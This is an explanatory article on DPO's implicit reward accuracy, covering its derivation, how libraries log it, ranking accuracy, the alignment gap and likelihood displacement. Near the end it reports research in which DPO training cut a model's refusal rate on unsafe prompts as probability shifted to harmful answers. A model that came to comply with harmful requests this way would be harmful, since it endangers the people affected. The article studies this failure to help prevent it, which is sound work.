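# What implicit reward accuracy on preference data tells us about alignment

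## What is implicit reward accuracy?

Implicit reward accuracy is a statistic developers use to check how a language model has responded to training on human preferences. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response an annotator preferred. Developers compare the trained model with the model it started from to give each response a score called the implicit reward. The accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score.

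The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. It became popular within months. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. The accuracy figure depends on a model of how people choose, a training objective, and the algebra that connects them.

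### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). In the *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's open-source library TRL, the example prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are longer and much less clear-cut. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each dialogue ends with two responses written by a language model and a label showing which one a human preferred.

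Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets contain either a single rater's choice or only the combined verdict of several raters. The label therefore doesn't show how close the choice was. According to Lambert, the labels in most popular DPO datasets now come from a strong language model rather than a person. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, took the chosen responses from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected ones from a very small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B). Accuracy on such data measures agreement with the rule that produced the labels and reflects human judgement only indirectly.

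Training needs some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single real number. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that the first beats the second is

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

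Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the predicted choices. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

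### Reward maximization with a penalty

Before DPO, the standard way to train on preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then train an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added linear layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. They train it to maximize the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

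In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, the language model that will produce the responses, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage starts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses.

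The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4$, or about 0.19. (All logarithms here are natural.)

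Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. They use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

### From the objective to the implicit reward

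The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability in the denominator. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is positive for every response, but its values do not add up to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by the total repairs that:

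$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

With this normalizing term in place, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)}\right] - \log Z(x)$$

The expectation is now itself a KL divergence, between the policy and the distribution in the denominator, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy at all. The minimum therefore lies where the divergence is zero, which is where the two distributions coincide:

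$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

The optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities according to reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses: A, with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and B, with reference probability 0.2 and reward 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the scaling factors are 1 for A and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for B. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.8 and 1.48, which sum to $Z = 2.28$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B.

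For a real language model nobody can carry out that sum, because it runs over every possible text. DPO gets around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term remains, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. In the example with A and B, the first term alone is about −0.08 for A and 0.12 for B. Each value is 0.08 below the full reward, but the gap between them is still 0.2.

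The first term is the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi_\theta$, trained to the optimum or not,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting $\hat r$ into the loss for an explicit reward model produces the DPO loss. Let $\Delta_w$ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, and $\Delta_l$ the same change for the rejected response. Each implicit reward is then $\beta$ times the matching change, and the loss is

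$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training on this loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. Pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order therefore get the largest weights. The reward margin of a pair is $\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss.

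### The accuracy formula and one worked pair

Implicit reward accuracy over $N$ preference pairs is the fraction with a positive margin:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > \hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not.

A language model produces a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the log-probability of the whole response is the sum over its tokens. For a response of ordinary length it is a large negative number. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair with these values:

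| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −115 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected response | −118 | −121 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, which is positive, so the pair counts as correct. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the policy predicts a 69% chance under the Bradley–Terry model that an annotator prefers the chosen response. At a margin of zero, the pair contributed 0.69 to the loss and had a weight of 0.5 in the next training step. These have fallen to 0.37 and 0.31.

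The pair would still count as correct with a margin of 0.001. It would also count if both responses had become less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability had fallen more. Once the policy is fixed, $\beta$ doesn't affect the count, because it multiplies both rewards by the same positive number. It does change the predicted probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-probabilities give a margin of 4 and a prediction of 98%.

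Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, but the policy that a reward produces depends on that size as well as on the ranking. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies, since multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. In the example with responses A and B, doubling the rewards to 0 and 0.4 leaves the ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged but raises the probability of B from 0.65 to 0.93.

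### A measure of change

Despite its name, the implicit reward need not be something the policy is trying to obtain. Any policy is the KL-regularized optimum of its own implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. If we substitute $\hat r$ for $r$ in the formula for the optimal policy, the factor $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Multiplying it by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives $\pi_\theta$, whose probabilities already add up to one, so the normalizing term is 1.

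Rafailov and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If reward functions are grouped together whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, each group contains exactly one function that is the implicit reward of some policy. DPO therefore loses no expressive power by using implicit rewards, because any preferences an explicit reward model can represent in Bradley–Terry form can also be represented by some policy.

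Neither result is evidence that a particular training run succeeded. A policy trained on randomly shuffled labels, or trained to answer everything in verse, is also the optimum of its own implicit reward. The implicit reward measures how much more or less probable a response became, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which that change favoured the chosen response.

Implicit reward accuracy therefore depends on both the policy and the reference model. If the reference model already gave the chosen responses far higher probabilities than the rejected ones, that difference cancels out of the ratio and does not raise the accuracy. Changing the reference model can change the accuracy even if the policy's weights stay the same. By default, TRL uses the policy from before DPO training as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable fine-tuned model for their dialogue experiment,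 so they made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on only the chosen responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues distinguish implicit reward accuracy from ranking accuracy, which compares the policy's own probabilities for the two responses without using a reference model.

### What training libraries log

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, every log-ratio is zero, and every pair is a tie between two rewards of zero. The accuracy of an untrained policy then depends entirely on how one counts equal scores. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, award half a point for a tie, which puts an untrained policy at 50%. The common libraries are stricter. TRL logs a quantity called `rewards/accuracies`, the proportion of examples in which the chosen reward is higher than the rejected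 one. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), part of the company's NeMo RL library, likewise tests whether the chosen reward is strictly greater. Under either rule the untrained policy scores 0, at least in exact arithmetic. A jump from 0 to around 50% in the first few steps of such a log means only that the ties have broken. (Pairs that the annotators themselves judged equal raise a separate problem.)

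Implementations don't always log rewards on the same scale. NVIDIA's code applies $\beta$ inside the loss but leaves it out of the rewards it reports, so it would report rewards of 5 and −3 for the worked pair. This doesn't change the accuracy. The same code also has an option to divide each reward by the number of tokens in the response, which does affect the accuracy. For example, if a chosen response of 200 tokens gains 5 in log-probability and a rejected response of 50 tokens gains 3, the chosen response has the higher total reward but the lower reward per token (0.025 versus 0.06).

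Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, written for the company's training service Tinker, includes a sample log from step 50 of a run, about 8% of the way through. The accuracy is 0.569, meaning that 145 of 255 pairs are in the right order. With so few pairs, the standard error is about three percentage points, so this accuracy is barely distinguishable from chance. The average loss is 0.684, just below the starting value of 0.693. The log lists an average margin of 0.0021, but the average chosen and rejected rewards differ by 0.021, ten times as much. The loss is consistent with the larger number, since an average margin of 0.0021 could not bring it below 0.692. Most likely, the code multiplied the margin by $\beta$ a second time. Such factors don't affect the accuracy, but anyone comparing margins across libraries should check for them first.

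### Where the figure is used

Implicit reward accuracy appears most often in training logs. Libraries can compute it with almost no extra computation because the loss already requires all four log-probabilities. Developers can also measure it on pairs held out from training and use it to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a run. Rafailov and colleagues did this with an explicit reward model in an experiment on film reviews. They trained the reward model for three epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

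The same formula works for explicit reward models if the output of the linear layer replaces $\hat r$. Benchmarks can therefore rank implicit and explicit reward models together. RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, scores DPO-trained policies by their implicit reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues use accuracy on unseen pairs to measure how well each kind generalizes.

Reward models of either kind can also select among newly written responses. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues used this as a demanding baseline for DPO and found that the benefit levelled off at around 128 responses in dialogue. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward to make new training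 data. A DPO-trained policy writes several responses to each prompt, the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards (after a correction for length) form a new preference pair, and the policy is trained again on these pairs. Ranking errors in the implicit reward then become errors in the next round's training labels.

Accuracy is always measured on existing responses. To evaluate the responses a policy generates, developers usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or a language model prefers the policy's response to one from another source. In the summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

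## Does a correct implicit reward mean the model favours the better response?

It doesn't have to. The implicit reward measures how far training moved a response's probability, and a move in the right direction may be too small to reverse the preference the model started with. Here is an example with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
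|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −120 | −122 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected response | −110 | −116 | −6 | −0.6 |

The margin is −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4, so the pair counts as correct. But the rejected response still has a log-probability 6 nats higher under the policy (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), which makes it about 400 times as probable as the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times before training. Training also made both responses less likely, the chosen one by a factor of 7 and the rejected one by a factor of 400.

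Ranking accuracy, which uses only the policy's own probabilities, counts the same pair as wrong. A short equation links the two measures. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response under a given model, and let $m$ be the reward margin. Then

$$\delta_{\text{policy}} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{m}{\beta}$$

For the pair above, this gives −6 = −10 + 0.4/0.1. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs with positive $m$, and ranking accuracy is the share with positive $\delta_{\text{policy}}$. Any positive margin keeps the chosen response ahead if the reference model already favours it, but if the reference model favours the rejected response, the margin has to be large enough to reverse that preference.

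The implicit reward can also be wrong when the policy favours the better response. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 10 nats and the policy favours it by only 6, the margin is −0.4, so the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit reward accuracy, because developers generate text from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. But they use ranking accuracy mainly to study what preference training does, and don't recommend it as a measure of model quality.

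### Ranking accuracy in trained models

In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on samples of 1,000 examples from six preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60% on most datasets. On test pairs from Anthropic's data, Zephyr 7B scored 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after it. GPT-2, a 2019 model with no preference training, scored 46.0%.

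The main exception was a synthetic dataset called Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, on which Zephyr scored 79.6% after DPO. But it had already scored 78.9% before DPO, so the high figure reflects pairs that were easy from the start. (Scores on another dataset, UltraFeedback, were under 4%, but there a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves one time in 24.)

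Few of these models came with a full record of their training data, so the low scores might only have meant that the datasets were unfamiliar. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on Anthropic's data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. But at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

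Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Margins also grew on many pairs that it ranked wrongly, such as the one in the table. These pairs would have counted as successes in a log of implicit reward accuracy.

### The loss needed to reverse a ranking

Chen and colleagues derive how far the loss on a pair must fall before the policy ranks it correctly. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ nats. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy has the right order if and only if

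$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The equation linking the two measures implies that the margin must reach $\beta c$ to make up a deficit of $c$ nats. The loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

In the example, $c$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the margin must reach 1 and the loss must fall to about 0.31 before the ranking changes. The loss started at 0.69 and has reached 0.51. While it is between 0.69 and 0.31, the model still ranks the worse response higher, even though the implicit reward is correct.

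The larger the deficit, the lower the loss needed to overcome it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a deficit of 47 nats requires a loss of about 0.009, at which the policy predicts a 99% chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response. The largest deficit among Chen and colleagues' printed examples is 457.6 nats, which would require a loss of around $10^{-20}$. The actual loss on that pair, averaged over three Pythia runs, was 3.05. This is above the starting value, so the implicit reward must also have been wrong in at least one run.

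Variants of DPO can have the same limitation. In identity preference optimization (IPO), the loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses exceeds the reference model's by $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting similar to $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, that amount is 5 nats. Perfect IPO training would therefore raise the pair's log-ratio from −10 to −5, and the model would still give the rejected response a higher probability.

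### What ideal training would achieve

A loss of 0.31 may be the wrong target if people disagree about the pair. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all possible raters who prefer the chosen response, and suppose that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues gives the policy that results from perfect optimization of either the DPO or the RLHF objective:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

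Taking logarithms turns the last factor into a gain of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ nats. If 70% of raters prefer the chosen response in the example, the gain is 10 × log(0.7/0.3), or about 8.5 nats. This is 1.5 nats short of the 10-nat deficit, so the ideal policy is still between four and five times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

The ideal policy's margin is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or 0.85 here. It is positive whenever a majority prefers the chosen response, regardless of how the reference model ranks the two responses. A perfectly trained model would therefore have a correct implicit reward on every pair with a majority preference, but could still rank many of those pairs incorrectly.

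The two theorems give the same threshold. At the ideal policy, the predicted preference probability equals $\alpha$, and reversing the order requires a prediction above $\sigma(\beta c)$. In the example this is 73%, so a 70% majority is slightly too small. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same majority would shift the log-ratio by 17 nats, which is enough to reverse the order.

### The alignment gap

Theorem 3.1 lets us calculate the ranking accuracy that a perfectly trained policy would have. Chen and colleagues call this the idealized ranking accuracy, and they call the difference between it and the observed accuracy the alignment gap. The calculation requires the rater share for each pair, which most datasets don't include, so they used the AlpacaFarm validation data, where four people had judged every pair. They didn't know $\beta$ for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The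 table gives the median of the five results beside the observed accuracy, first for whole responses and then with each log-probability divided by the number of tokens.

| Model | Observed, whole response | Idealized, whole response | Observed, per token | Idealized, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
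| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 percentage points (Gemma, per token) to 59 (Llama 2, whole response).

The idealized figures are probably too high, because when all four raters agreed, the calculation assumed that about 99.9% of raters would prefer the same response. But a response that only 80% of people prefer would still win all four votes 41% of the time.

The results for large $\beta$ are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 10$, even a 99.9% share shifts the log-probability ratio between the two responses by only 0.7 nats, so an ideal policy should rank nearly every pair as its reference model does. Zephyr before DPO ranks about 42% of these pairs correctly, yet the lowest idealized accuracy for Zephyr is 90%. For that to be right, the reference model would have to favour the worse response by less than 0.7 nats in almost half of all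 pairs, but gaps of tens of nats over a whole response are common.

The per-token figures also exaggerate the effect of training, by a factor of about 200 for a 200-token response. The formula adds the gain once to the log-ratio of the whole response, whereas the per-token calculation adds all of it to an average over tokens.

This means the size of the alignment gap is uncertain, but it does not affect the observed accuracies or the finding that DPO reversed few rankings.

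### Why low ranking accuracy can be intended

A policy that the KL penalty holds close to the reference model will keep many of that model's preferences. In the example with a 70% majority, the ideal policy cuts the rejected response's advantage from a factor of 22,000 to less than 5. To reverse the order, the policy would have to overestimate the majority at more than 73%. Developers who want more reversals can lower $\beta$ and accept a larger departure from the reference model.

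It is difficult to say how much of the low accuracy has this cause, because Anthropic's data contain only one label per pair and nobody can calculate from them which rankings an ideal policy would have reversed. Ranking accuracy kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, so longer training does reverse more pairs, but by then the model was fitting individual labels and predicting new ones less well.

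Response length is another reason to be careful with ranking accuracy. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones. In the pair with the deficit of 457.6 nats, the chosen response is a paragraph of about 150 words on choosing a VPN service, while the rejected response is just "You're welcome."

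Suppose a policy gave the short reply only once in a million conversations. The reply's log-probability would be about −14, while the paragraph's, at an average of one nat per token, would be about −200. The policy would almost always write something longer, but it would still rank this pair wrongly because it spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible paragraphs.

The same effect probably explains the results on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies of 23% to 25% on its test pairs, far below chance. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the accuracies to between 40% and 45%. But they point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so the corrected figure doesn't describe the text a policy would produce either.

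Even for responses of equal length, ranking accuracy only compares the probabilities of two exact texts. The policy in the first table gives them probabilities of roughly $10^{-53}$ and $10^{-51}$, so it will in practice never write either. Users care more about whether the policy tends to write responses like the chosen one. The implicit reward compares the same text under two models, so the low starting probability of a long response cancels. This makes it a clearer measure of what training changed, but it doesn't show what the trained policy tends to write.

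### Is the equivalence of DPO and RLHF conditional?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a much stronger conclusion from wrongly ranked pairs. They argue that the derivation of DPO contains a hidden assumption, namely that the optimal RLHF policy gives every human-preferred response a higher probability than its rejected alternative. For this to hold, the reference model's log-ratio must satisfy

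$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair, where $r^*$ is the true reward behind people's choices. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds throughout the dataset. Where it fails, they say, DPO pursues an advantage relative to the reference model while RLHF pursues the original trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

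The example with a 70% majority violates the condition, since −10 is below −8.5. We can therefore use it to check the theorem. If raters label this pair many times, a share $\alpha$ of the labels will favour the chosen response and the rest will favour the other one. The average DPO loss is then

$$L(m) = -\alpha\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\alpha$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=\alpha$. This optimal margin doesn't depend on how the reference model ranks the two responses. When $\alpha$ is 70%, the margin is 0.85 and the policy log-ratio is −1.5, which is also the RLHF optimum. DPO and RLHF therefore both leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one.

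Yang and colleagues accept part of this in an appendix. They write that the algebraic substitution in DPO's derivation holds whichever response the optimal policy prefers, and that the assumption is needed only for the DPO and RLHF objectives to be equivalent. Their reason is that the DPO loss on a pair always falls as the margin grows, so DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, while RLHF stops at a finite value.

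This is true if every label on the pair favours the same response. With $\alpha = 1$ the slope of the loss is always negative, so the loss has no minimum. But the same is true for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates it, raise the policy's margin slightly and show that the loss falls. The calculation doesn't depend on the violation, so it would work for any other pair. The other half of their proof treats the RLHF optimum as the minimum of the DPO loss, which requires some labels favouring each response.

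The derivation is therefore sound, and the failure comes from finite data. In a dataset with one label per pair, a 70% preference looks the same as a 100% preference. An explicit reward model trained on that label has the same problem, because its loss has the same form. In practice the margins stay finite, because developers stop training early and the network has to fit many pairs at once.

Yang and colleagues also argue that weak gradients keep the policy from correcting a wrong ranking. A pair's weight in training, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin grows. But as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, it starts at one half for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks the two responses. In the example, the weight would be 0.27 at the point where the ranking changes. With a deficit of 47 nats, the weight at that point would be 0.009, and progress would be very slow.

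Whether slow progress is a problem depends on how much the raters agree. The weight equals the policy's predicted probability that a rater would choose the other response. If raters are unanimous, small weights delay a reversal that ideal training would make. If 70% prefer the chosen response, the policy should stop before the reversal anyway.

Yang and colleagues measured a violation rate of 45.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats, but the true reward differences averaged only 0.02, which at this $\beta$ is equivalent to 0.2 nats. A difference of that size corresponds to a preference of 50.5%, practically a coin toss. A 90% preference would correspond to 22 nats, about a hundred times as much. With reward differences this small, the violation rate is almost the same as the share of pairs in which the reference model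 gives the rejected response the higher probability. For one of their other reference models, the two figures are 52.9% and 53.2%.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the policy must favour the chosen response more strongly. To test it, they made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses, then trained on the remaining data with the original labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, the length-corrected win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. With the ordinary reference model, the win rates were much closer, 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

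These results suggest that an extra margin helps when the reference model is bad. They don't show an error in DPO's derivation, since a KL penalty would tie an RLHF policy to the same bad model. Yang and colleagues agree that the RLHF optimum would also favour the rejected response in such cases, and describe this as the correct result of RLHF's trade-off. They also tested a version that replaces negative reference log-ratios with zero, which removes the supposed fault directly. Its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so CPO's advantage must come largely from something else.

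A policy can still assign higher probability to the rejected responses when its loss is falling and its implicit reward accuracy is high. To detect this, a developer has to compare the policy's own log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In the first table, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 2 nats during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood displacement. The DPO loss permits it because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. A change of −2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one gives the same loss as +4 and 0, or −100 and −104.

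A fall in probability isn't always a problem. If both responses in each held-out pair come from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Some responses must therefore become less likely. Ideally these would be the rejected ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

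Displacement is more likely when the two responses are similar. If they share much of their wording or have similar internal representations in the model, a training step that lowers one's probability tends to lower the other's too. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both.

A model might answer an unsafe request with one of two similar refusals, each with probability 0.40, and comply with probability 0.20. If an annotator prefers the first refusal, training on that preference could change the probabilities to 0.25 for the chosen refusal, 0.05 for the rejected one and 0.70 for compliance. The implicit reward is correct because the chosen refusal's probability fell by less than the rejected one's, even though the model now refuses 30% of the time, down from 80%.

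Razin, Malladi and colleagues observed something close to this when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how similar two responses are based on the model's internal numerical representations of the text. Removing pairs with a high length-normalized CHES score prevented the loss of refusals. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), this filtering can work better than adding a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response.

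The usual RLHF objective penalizes changes to the probability of every possible response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a modified objective, which penalizes changes only to the probabilities of responses in the dataset, leads to exactly the same DPO loss. A low loss is therefore compatible with solutions to either optimization problem.

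The solutions can be very different. Let $t$ be the policy's probability for a dataset response divided by the reference model's. Under the modified objective, the KL penalty for that response is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Suppose some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any response in it. Moving a little probability from the dataset response to the outside response doesn't lower the expected reward or add a new penalty, and it reduces the existing penalty whenever $t$ is above $1/e$. At the optimum, every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, has at most 37% of its probability under the reference model.

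The condition about the outside response is easy to meet, since a typical prompt has two responses in the dataset and countless others outside it. In the first table, the chosen response kept 14% of its probability and the rejected one 0.2%, so both are within the bound. The result shows that the preference pairs alone can't rule out such a solution, because they determine only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. It doesn't prove that training will find one. Yang and colleagues face the same limit when they extend their equivalence result from pairs to whole policies. They must assume that chains of comparisons connect the responses to each prompt, and even then the comparisons cover only responses in the dataset.

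*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two ways training can shift probability. In "squeezing", the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. In "valley collapse", training suppresses already improbable responses much more severely than others.

Several methods reduce displacement. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a measure whose penalty is lowest at $t = 1$, so that the penalty no longer encourages a response's probability to fall. In the resulting loss, the effective $\beta$ for a response rises as its probability drops, which counteracts further falls. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that a simple change to DPO mitigates the problem and gives better results than DPO on MT-Bench,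 a test of multi-turn conversation. Implicit reward accuracy alone wouldn't show whether such a method had worked, because it doesn't change when both responses' probabilities fall by the same factor.

### Comparing a DPO model with its baseline

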